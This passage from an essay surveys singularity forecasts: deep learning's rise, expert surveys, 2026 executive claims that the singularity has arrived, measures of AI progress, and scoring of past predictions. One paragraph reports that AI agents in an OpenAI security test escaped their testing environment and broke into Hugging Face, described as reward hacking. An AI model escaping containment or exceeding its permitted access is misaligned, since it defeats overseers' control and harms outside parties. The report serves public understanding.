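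Yudkowsky called the "geek religion" reading an annoying fourth meaning of the singularity, and complained that people who used it had understood none of the other three. Kurzweil replied that his forecasts came from data on computing. They have a point, because an argument can resemble a religious one and still be correct, and none of Good's premises is about salvation. To refute Good, a critic has to find a premise that fails, such as the proportionality thesis.

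The resemblance is more relevant to the dates, because someone who hopes to escape death by living until 2045 has a motive to accept weak evidence that the singularity will arrive by then. That is a reason to check Kurzweil's figures closely, as Modis and Allen did.

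## Deep learning and the claim that the singularity has begun, 2012 to 2026

A year after Allen and Greaves argued that the software for human-level AI was far off, a program called AlexNet easily won a contest to recognise what photographs show. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built it with two students. AlexNet was a neural network, so it learned what a dog or a bus looks like from examples rather than from rules its builders had written. The AI textbooks of the 1980s had left neural networks out, but in the decade after AlexNet's win they became the main method in AI. By 2026 leaders of several companies that build them were saying that the singularity had begun.

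### Learning instead of rules

A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, which control how strongly each unit in one layer affects the units in the next. To train a network, engineers give it a labelled photograph, compare its answer with the label, and adjust every weight slightly to make the error smaller. Networks with one layer of weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns, as Minsky and Papert had shown. Extra layers overcome this limit but make it harder to tell how much a weight in the middle contributed to the error. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a method called backpropagation, which calculates each weight's contribution by working backwards from the error one layer at a time.

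Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and the result by another. The input is 1 and the weights are 0.5 and 2, so the output is 1, but the right answer is 3. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by twice that increase, because the second weight doubles it, while a small increase in the second weight raises the output by half that increase. The first weight therefore gets four times the adjustment. Changing the weights to 0.9 and 2.1 gives an output of 1.89, and further rounds bring it close to 3. Real networks have millions or billions of weights and a non-linear step between layers, but their weights are adjusted on the same principle.

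Most of this work happened outside the departments that had led AI, as Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms*. Research on language changed in a similar way. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's group stopped writing rules for speech recognition and instead used a large collection of text to calculate which words were likely to follow others. Much of the text was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. By about 1992, statistical methods like these had replaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research, though IBM didn't call the work AI.

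Learning from data removed the need to write rules by hand, the most expensive step in building an expert system. A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and in doing so picks up much of the everyday knowledge that Lenat wanted people to type into Cyc. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reports a talk in which Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, says the field "started just imitating human beings" around 2020.

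The new method has its own drawbacks. An engineer could trace a mistake by XCON to a rule and change it, but no single weight in a network corresponds to a fact about disk drives. Most training also ends before people start using a model, so the model doesn't keep learning on the job as a new employee does.

This history partly supports Moravec, who thought AI lacked computing power, against McCarthy, who thought it lacked ideas. Researchers had backpropagation by 1986, but it needed far more computing and data than they could get, and AlexNet ran on cheap graphics processors that didn't exist then. McCarthy was also partly right, because researchers had to invent new kinds of network.

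### What experts expected

Surveys of AI experts had been rare since Michie's in 1972 but became regular after 2012. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 549 people for their forecasts, including conference participants, members of the Greek AI association and the field's hundred most-cited authors. The research project AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading conferences since 2016. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported the views of a panel questioned in April and May.

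| Survey | Who answered | What machines must be able to do | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 to 2013 | 170 people | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 researchers | The same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 researchers | The same | 2047 |
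| AI Impacts, published September 2026 | AI researchers | The same | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | A panel of experts | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a professional at the 90th percentile | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The medians differ largely because the questions do. Doing most jobs as well as a typical person is much easier than beating a top professional at all of them. Even small changes of wording affect the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. Since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so these dates are clearly not careful calculations.

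The panel's median date of 2050 also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Its median member gave that an 80% chance, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the date for an even chance is later. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Comparing dates within one series avoids most of these problems. In AI Impacts' surveys, the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and about 16 in 2026. In the 1990s, Platt had mocked AI enthusiasts because their date stayed thirty years away. In these surveys the wait has shrunk by more than the time that passed, as one would expect if respondents kept seeing more progress than they had predicted, but this doesn't show that their new date is right.

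According to Russell, almost all the heads of the companies trying to build human-level AI give much earlier dates, from 2027 to 2030. He points out that they see newer models than he does. They also need to raise enormous sums from investors, so their dates aren't independent evidence.

Fewer experts expected an intelligence explosion. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level machines within two years, and a 75% chance that it would within thirty. In the 2016 survey, 29% of researchers thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and 50% thought this unlikely or quite unlikely.

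### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published the essay *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." But he expected the change to come "bit by bit" and to feel "impressive but manageable" to people living through it. People were already using AI to do AI research faster, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He acknowledged that this wasn't the same as a system rewriting its own code without human help.

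Altman's opening combines two of the three schools that Yudkowsky had separated in 2007, the event horizon that nobody can see past and the runaway growth of intelligence. Later he adds the third, Kurzweil's, by describing progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. The three don't fit together. Altman forecasts useful robots for 2027 and says that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, so he claims to see a good deal past the horizon. The shape of the curve also gives no reason to pick 2025 as a starting point, just as it gave Kurzweil no reason to pick 2045.

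Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was more cautious when he closed Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026. He said he thought people would look back and realise that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Reece, 2026). In a conversation published the next month, he repeated the line and imagined looking back from ten years ahead (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). The phrase suggests that the singularity is still to come, so it isn't quite a claim that it has begun. But he also told a reporter that the word, as he interpreted it, "means the era that we're in" (Albergotti, 2026).

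Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, had said more bluntly in January that "we have entered the singularity", and on 22 July he posted, "We are in the Singularity." In a podcast released three days later, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added, "This is the moment." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes Altman recalling that he and his colleagues used to discuss the singularity over lunch "in a very not-serious way".

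In August, Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, and they had figures to support the claim. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that new sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, and that the median business to join in 2026 was making 50% more than the median 2025 joiner had at the same stage. This is good evidence that AI was helping people to start businesses, but not that it was more intelligent than humans, since cheap and competent software could have the same effect.

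On 17 October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here." He published the lecture in his newsletter as *Import AI 477*. He defined the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up, and he thought convincing evidence of its start had appeared that year. His examples included AI's part in proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems, viruses that biologists had designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment.

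Clark quoted Vinge's 1993 paper in support, but the sentence he chose starts with the condition "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". Clark claimed that AI was better at software development than the vast majority of software engineers, which is much less than Vinge required. His definition is closer to the one in Stiegler's 1989 story, where change is simply too fast to keep up with. In an earlier conversation published by Wisdom of Crowds, Clark had said that, if pressed, he would name 2028 for the arrival of recursive self-improvement. By his own dates, the singularity began about two years before recursive self-improvement, the process that Good expected to drive it.

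Clark also described an extreme, "singularity-esque" scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which the American economy grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. These figures, from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, imply growth of about 9% a year, which would double the economy in a little under eight years. No rich country has grown that fast for long, but it is slow compared with Vinge's transition, which might take a month or two.

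These declarations are better understood as claims that AI has begun to speed up progress noticeably, which is the moderate version of Kurzweil's view. None of the men who made them claimed to have a machine that surpasses every person at designing machines, as Good's argument requires. They also didn't claim that the future had become unknowable, and they kept making forecasts about it, mostly optimistic ones. Kurzweil's singularity, in which people merge with their machines, is further off still. Altman wrote only that "the merge happens slowly".

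### The replies

Russell doubted that Altman believed his own claim. According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Russell pointed out that Altman had said a month earlier that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a good reply if *singularity* has Good's meaning, but it is weaker against the gentle version, in which the change has already started but is far from complete.

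In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the people announcing the singularity had defined it, so he checked their claim against older definitions. He wrote that people could still switch the systems off and hadn't merged with them, and he didn't think the future had become impossible to foresee. He called it "laughable" to say that AI had reached the level Good described. By his count, current AI could do at most two of the ten things he had listed in a bet about human-level AI. He preferred Hassabis's term "foothills" and thought superintelligence would most likely not arrive this decade.

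Marcus wrote before Clark's lecture, which did include a definition, and his count dates from July. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers from an unreleased model. According to Kahn, these addressed more than 370 open problems. Mathematicians will need months or years to check and understand the papers. Some mathematicians may already have reached the singularity in Clark's sense, since they can't keep up. But proving theorems is different from designing better AI, even though AI research uses mathematics.

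Much of the argument that summer was about a security test at OpenAI, in which the company's AI agents escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, told Business Insider that AI had already "slipped from our control". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called the incident reward hacking, meaning that the agents pursued the score they had been told to maximise by means that nobody intended. They had not started choosing their own goals, but he didn't think this made the systems safe. He said in Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* that the leading companies might need to coordinate on a slowdown.

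Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of the incident seems right, but a runaway depends little on whether machines choose their own goals. Good's argument assumes only a machine that is very good at design. An AI that improved AI because its owners told it to could still start an intelligence explosion.

Other critics reassured readers, correctly, that OpenAI had been able to shut the agents down. But that ability is of limited use when a developer doesn't know what its agents are doing. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and according to its own technical report, OpenAI traced it to its agents only on 20 July.

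Bostrom thought AI showed the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but couldn't yet learn continually. He likened using it to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", as The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports. He also compared the singularity to crossing a black hole's horizon without noticing. If that is right, neither Altman's feeling that the moment has come nor the sceptics' feeling that life is still normal can show whether we have crossed it.

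### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons rose from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours in early 2026, or about seven and a half doublings in two years.

However fast the growth, it is a runaway only if the doublings keep getting shorter, as they do in Solomonoff's model. There is some sign of this in METR's doubling time, which was about seven months over the whole period from 2019 to 2025 but about three months since 2024 (nearer four in later estimates). One change of pace could be the start of a runaway or a single step up to a faster but steady rate, perhaps because companies found a better training method.

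Measurements above sixteen hours would help to tell runaway growth from steady growth, but METR says they are unreliable with its present tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need enough tasks that are hard for it. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, reached "at least" sixteen hours.

The shrinking gaps between new models are weaker evidence. Anthropic took 444 days to replace Claude 3 Opus with Claude Opus 4, and the next two replacements took 186 and 73 days. By 2026 the average gap was about 60 days. But a company can release models more often by making each improvement smaller, and version numbers are partly a marketing decision.

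### AI doing AI research

Good's argument depends on machines that design machines, so evidence about AI research is more relevant than evidence about mathematics or start-ups. Most of this evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its products. In a test of speeding up model-training code, Mythos Preview achieved an average speedup of about 52 times, compared with about four times for a skilled person. In an experiment on a safety problem, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap in performance, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, people chose that problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic said models were still much weaker at choosing goals.

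In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. If the ratings are roughly right, the increase is large. But Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress due to AI.

These results are compatible because the slowest parts of a job limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose that AI did some share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before:

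| Share of the work done instantly | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The first row suggests why a large change in who does the work might have only a modest effect on its speed, though it isn't a strict limit because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. Clark said in Bangkok that Anthropic's researchers now produced almost ten times as much code as in its first four years. If the company's progress has not even doubled, writing code wasn't the main bottleneck. The table also shows how the effect could become sudden, since raising Claude's share of the work from 90% to 99% speeds it up far more than raising it from nothing to 50%. Some of the remaining work would be experiments, which take time on expensive computers whoever designs them.

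Also in September, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops from AI to AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. In Yudkowsky's terms, each improvement was triggering fewer than one other of similar size. If the figure were 0.6, one improvement by people would lead to 0.6 more, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5. AI would then multiply the effect of human work by 2.5, but progress would still stop if people stopped working. At 0.9 the total is 10, and at 1 it grows without limit. A loop can therefore be valuable well before it sustains itself, and a fairly small further gain could make it self-sustaining.

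That month, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than twenty researchers. The paper's tentative extrapolations suggested that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. If so, most of the work in the table could shift to machines within two years. But such projects are much longer than anything METR could reliably measure, and extrapolating from short tasks assumes that long ones don't need some further ability, such as the continual learning that Bostrom thought was missing.

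In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, though nobody had verified the proof. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, then wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He warned that people might lose control of AI that improved itself without constraint. But he described automated AI research as something forthcoming models could do, and did not claim that existing models were already doing it on their own.

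## How the dated forecasts turned out

I. J. Good gave three dates for machines that would far surpass people, and all three have passed without such a machine. Most later forecasts are still open in December 2026 because their dates are around 2030 or later. Some forecasters also revised their dates. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s, and in *Scientific American* he gave 2040 as the date for a robot with a person's intellect.

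| Author and year | What the author predicted | Date | Grounds | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | A machine that designs its successors | 1978 | Personal guess | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | By 2000 | Personal judgement | Failed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Personal judgement | Failed |
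| Vinge, 1983 | Intelligence greater than human | "Soon" | None given | Too vague |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Problem-solving near a human's in several fields | Mid-1990s to mid-2020s | Personal judgement | Too vague |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Machines with 100 times the capacity of all computer scientists | About 2036 | Model of computing costs | Open |
| Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | By 2038 | Hardware trend | Open |
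| Waltz, 1988 | A machine as intelligent as a person | "Well beyond 2017" | Hardware trend and judgement | Too vague |
| Vinge, 1993 | Intelligence greater than human | 2005 to 2030 | Hardware trend | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 and after | A robot with a person's intellect | By 2040 | Hardware trend | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Trends in computing and brain scanning | Open |
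| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | The same | Open |

Solomonoff's forecast for the mid-2020s is the hardest to score. It could be counted as correct on a generous reading, because AI systems now write research papers in mathematics, one of the fields he named, but a strict reading would also require the general theory of problem solving that he expected to come first. His remarks about method have held up better than his milestones. He thought a machine would have to learn English from examples, much as a child does, because nobody could program every shade of meaning by hand. Language models do learn from examples, though from far more words than any child hears.

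Even a forecast with a year is hard to judge if its terms are vague. Open Philanthropy noted that forecasters rarely say exactly what level of ability they mean. If the test requires a machine to match people in every occupation, the machine will be far better than people at most of them by the time it passes. Someone using an easier test could announce success years earlier while agreeing on all the facts.

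### Hardware arrived on time

Several of these authors also predicted when computers would match the brain's processing power or memory, and those forecasts are much easier to check.

| Forecast | What it required | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations a second for $10 million | Before 2010 | 2003 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations a second for $1,000 | By 2030 | About 2017 |
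| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ operations a second in a cheap machine | 2020s | Mid-2020s |
| Waltz, 1988 | 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes of memory for $20 million | 2017 | Not yet |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ operations a second in a supercomputer | By 2010 | 2011 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ operations a second for $1,000 | About 2020 | Not yet |

Moravec was the most accurate. In 2003 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple computers into a machine that ran at just over 10¹³ operations a second and cost about $5 million. The dates for personal computers are based on counting graphics processors, which seems fair because AI programs run on them. Waltz's forecast required memory to cost 50 cents a gigabyte by 2017, but it still cost several dollars then.

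Human-level AI did not follow in 2003, but Moravec had expected robots with human intelligence only decades later, after the hardware had become cheap. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that lists failed forecasts, treats 2010 as a missed date for general AI, although it concludes that the hardware trend held. In a 1998 paper, Moravec argued that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster computers. Neural networks fit this pattern, since they improved rapidly once cheap graphics processors were available.

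His method looks worse when applied to a forecast with an earlier date. In Scientific American he predicted that by 2010 person-sized robots with roughly a lizard's cognitive abilities would be able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. By 2010 people could buy small robot vacuum cleaners, but nothing like the machine he described. The hardware for it was on schedule, so the delay must have had mostly other causes.

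Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, argue that people are fairly good at predicting *grind*, progress that comes from a lot of work and money, but bad at predicting *insight*. Faster chips come from the work of thousands of engineers, whose successes and failures average out, whereas an insight may depend on one person having one idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, since mathematicians seldom try to predict when it will be proved. (Claude's possible part in a proof, still unverified, suggests that machines may change how long insights take, but this doesn't make insights easier to date.) A forecast that goes from computing power straight to AI therefore has to show that no new insight is necessary, and Armstrong and Sotala found that this step was often missing.

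Companies now train each leading AI model on tens of thousands of processors, and a single processor exceeds both of Moravec's estimates for a brain. If those estimates are right, training these models has taken far more computing power than a brain uses. Vinge allowed for something like this in 1993, when he expected intelligent machines only after hardware had become much more powerful than human brains.

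### Vinge's window

Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the entire range Good gave in 1970 fell before that year. Vinge's range runs through the end of 2030, so his forecast has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

*Boys Who Cried AI* treats Vinge's forecast as having expired in 2023, thirty years after his paper. There is some justification for this, because Vinge wrote that he believed the event would occur within thirty years, and it didn't. But he also named explicit years because "within thirty years" was ambiguous, so those years are the fairer test.

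Vinge's forecast is still open, but each year without the event counts against it a little. Suppose somebody in 1993 had given a 90% chance that the event would come within his window, spread evenly over its 26 years, and a 10% chance that it would come later or never. By the end of 2026, 22 of those years have passed without it. The remaining four years had about 14 percentage points between them, against 10 for later or never, so the chance that the event comes by the end of 2030 is now 58%, down from 90%. Vinge gave no such figures, and this illustration ignores everything people have learned about AI since 1993.

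Vinge's expected signs give a mixed result:

- **Hardware.** Hardware didn't level off in the early 2000s, which was Vinge's main sign that there would be no singularity. The clock speed of processors did stop rising quickly around 2004, because faster chips overheated, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead and total computing power kept growing.
- **Higher-level jobs.** He expected automation to move up to more skilled work. This is happening in programming, where Anthropic says Claude writes most of its new code.
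- **Unemployment.** He expected true technological unemployment to arrive at last. It has not done so on a large scale.
- **Creative work.** Image generators can now produce almost anything visible, as the comic-book writers who spoke to Vinge had feared. But Vinge expected creative people to find the future unimaginable, and their usual complaint is that machines copy their work and take their jobs.
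- **The spread of ideas.** Nobody has a good measure of whether radical ideas now become commonplace within eighteen months or so. Vinge's own idea is a counterexample, since it took about forty years to get from *Omni* to the speeches of chief executives.
- **The singularity as a commonplace.** Vinge predicted that the notion would loom larger until everybody was familiar with it. By 2026 this was largely true.

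The signs that came true fit a singularity, but most of them also fit a world in which AI is just very useful. Vinge's picture of a future without a singularity included "awesome" signal processing by powerful computers that never woke up, so good speech recognition and convincing pictures don't help distinguish between his two futures. The hardware sign is the most informative, because he said what would happen in each case, and it favours the singularity. It is still weak evidence, since chips could keep improving for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

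### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil's main forecast dates have not yet arrived, but in 1999 he also published many forecasts for 2009. When he marked them himself in 2010, he counted 127 out of 147 (86%) as entirely or essentially correct. Armstrong later asked volunteers to mark forecasts from the same book, and they judged fewer than half to be true or weakly true. They rated his forecasts for 2019 even lower.

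Much of the gap probably comes from wording. If a forecast says that people will commonly use some device by 2009, a lenient judge may count it as correct if shops sell the device, while a strict one will ask how many people use it. The forecaster also knows what he meant, and may give himself credit for that even when he wrote something stronger. The volunteers' judgments deserve more trust because they had no stake in the result, though they had to guess what he meant.

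Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists and found that people who apply a few big ideas to every question generally do badly, even when the ideas are correct. One of his examples is the idea that Moore's law is supremely important. Growth in computing is little help in predicting whether people will want a product or whether governments will allow it. But Kurzweil's dates for computing power itself were also too early, by one year for supercomputers and by at least six for $1,000 machines.

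Kurzweil predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and has called this one of his "key (and consistent)" predictions. Language models have already fooled judges in conversations of a few minutes, but his bet with Mitch Kapor requires much longer interviews. The bet could therefore remain undecided after most people have lost interest in the test.

### What the collected forecasts show

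Armstrong and Sotala tried to judge forecasters as a group. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave dates for human-level machines. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecast gave a range. If a forecast gave a date only for a somewhat weaker or stronger machine, he used that date unchanged.

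The predicted dates differed widely, often by fifty years. They also tended to fall 16 to 25 years after the forecast. That range included 21 of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that recent forecasts probably had the same errors as old ones.

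Both conclusions have since run into trouble. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the comparison of experts with non-experts to a misread column in the spreadsheet. The column recorded how people had reached their dates, and one of the possible entries was "expert authority". This covered experts who relied on intuition, but also non-experts who relied on experts. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the unreliable *Life* article, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter didn't. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the forecasts by profession:

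| Who made the forecast | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who work on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who try to build general AI expect it sooner than other AI researchers do, and outsiders expect it much later. The differences are clear, although each group is small. Researchers on general AI may know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic, so we can't tell from these differences who is right.

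AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* found similar differences after cleaning up the collection. It removed duplicates, survey results that the original had counted as single forecasts, and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years. It also added some missing forecasts, for a total of 65. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for researchers working on general AI, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

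AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different flaw in the comparison with failed forecasts. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, three people forecast AI, one in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By the end of 2010, all three forecasts from 1980 have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. The failures include three ten-year forecasts but only one thirty-year forecast, although people made four of each. Failed forecasts should therefore be shorter on average than forecasts in general. Armstrong and Sotala found that the two look the same and inferred that recent forecasters behave like earlier ones, but the similarity implies that they behave differently.

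AI Impacts found that forecasts from before and after 2000 looked much alike, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a forecast and the wait it predicted. The six forecasts from before 1980 were an exception. All of them predicted waits below the median of 30 years, which had a 1 in 64 probability of happening by chance. But Michie's much larger survey from the early 1970s was not unusually optimistic, so the early forecasts were probably optimistic because of who chose to speak in public.

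The recount still shows a rough tendency to predict AI in "about twenty years". In Armstrong's figures, 78% of forecasts were for the next 75 years. If they had been spread evenly over that time, about 16% of all forecasts would have fallen 10 to 25 years ahead, but 36% did. One cynical explanation is that twenty years is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far off for a wrong forecast to embarrass them before they retire. A forecast date that keeps moving can also be reasonable. If AI has a steady 3% chance of arriving each year, the year by which it has an even chance of having arrived stays about 23 years away until it arrives.

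### The Maes-Garreau law

A related suspicion is that people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. Kevin Kelly called this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers and found that the dates matched the years the predictors would turn seventy, but nobody kept her data.

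The Maes-Garreau law fails for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after the expected death, 17% would have fallen within those five years. If people chose dates to suit their own lifespans, older forecasters should predict much shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017 in the later version of the data. Solomonoff, born in 1926, put his infinity point in the year he would have turned 110.

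Many people do expect AI within their lifetimes, but that needs no special explanation, since someone aged forty who forecasts AI in twenty or thirty years will probably expect to live to see it. AI Impacts suggests that the law may apply better to forecasts of copying minds or of the singularity, which might save the forecaster from death. The data don't test that, so wishful thinking could still affect a forecast like Kurzweil's of a singularity in 2045.

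### Whose forecasts these are

Any pattern in the collected forecasts depends on whose forecasts were included. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 into 5 by the first AI scientists, 18 by the futurists who formed a close group in the 1990s, 23 from Alexander Kruel's interviews in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. These add up to 75. The 29 is probably a slip for 19, because he also says the first three groups make up about 70% of the total, and 46 out of 65 is 71%.

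The futurists talked to each other on the same mailing lists, so their 18 forecasts are not independent. Kruel interviewed a wider range of people, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier, but most of the interviews appeared on a website that the Singularity Institute had created. The institute also paid for the search that produced the collection. Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts in machine learning would have found a fairly different set.

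Public forecasts also come mostly from people who want to make one. AI Impacts compared them with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates about ten years later, though the gap varied a lot. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guessed that dates were earlier by perhaps another two decades because optimists tend to become experts. The guess was reasonable at the time, but researchers in later surveys have moved their dates earlier as they saw what new systems could do. Either the bias was smaller than AI Impacts thought, or AI improved enough to outweigh it.

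### The argument from past failure

The record gives good reason to distrust any single date for human-level AI. In most fields people need feedback to become good at judging, and these forecasters get almost none because the event happens only once. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined several well-known cases and concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that predictions of all types needed more uncertainty. Sceptics often go further, arguing that today's predictions will be wrong because people have predicted human-level AI for seventy years and have always been wrong.

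Good's missed forecasts give a rough idea of how much longer than predicted the wait may be. In 1962 he expected to wait 16 years, but 64 years later the machine he predicted still doesn't exist, so the wait is at least four times as long as he thought. For his 1965 forecast of up to 35 years, it is at least 1.7 times as long. If somebody now predicts human-level AI in three years and is wrong by the same proportions, it will take at least 5 to 12 years. That is a much longer wait, but it isn't a reason to think that human-level AI is a century away.

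The argument also relies on failures that would have happened whether human-level AI was close, distant or impossible. Until such AI exists, every forecast of its arrival whose date has passed must be wrong. The failures alone therefore can't show whether it will arrive in 2028 or 2128.

Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened from the length of the wait so far. It assumes that the chance is the same every year but unknown. After *n* years without success, it gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that success comes within the next *m* years. AI research began in 1956, so *n* is 70, and the chance for the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. That is too high to ignore, even though the rule treats 2026 as no more promising than 1966, which is very unfavourable to AI given how much computers have improved.

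Good's dates came from personal judgement and were wrong, while Moravec's hardware dates came from a measured trend and were right or too cautious. Readers can therefore assess a new forecast by asking what it extrapolates, and whether that quantity leads to human-level AI without some further insight. Sceptical forecasts deserve the same scrutiny, since the researchers who moved their dates much earlier between 2016 and 2026 later judged their original forecasts too pessimistic.

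Some forecasts that people counted as failures were only early. The computing pioneer Edmund Berkeley expected machines to act as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks cited him as an example of misplaced optimism. Brooks accepted 37 years later that the prediction had aged well.

One prominent forecast is now reaching its target date. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Anthropic expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. If no such AI appears by spring 2027, Anthropic will have been wrong about the date, though it will not yet be clear whether the error is one year or fifty.
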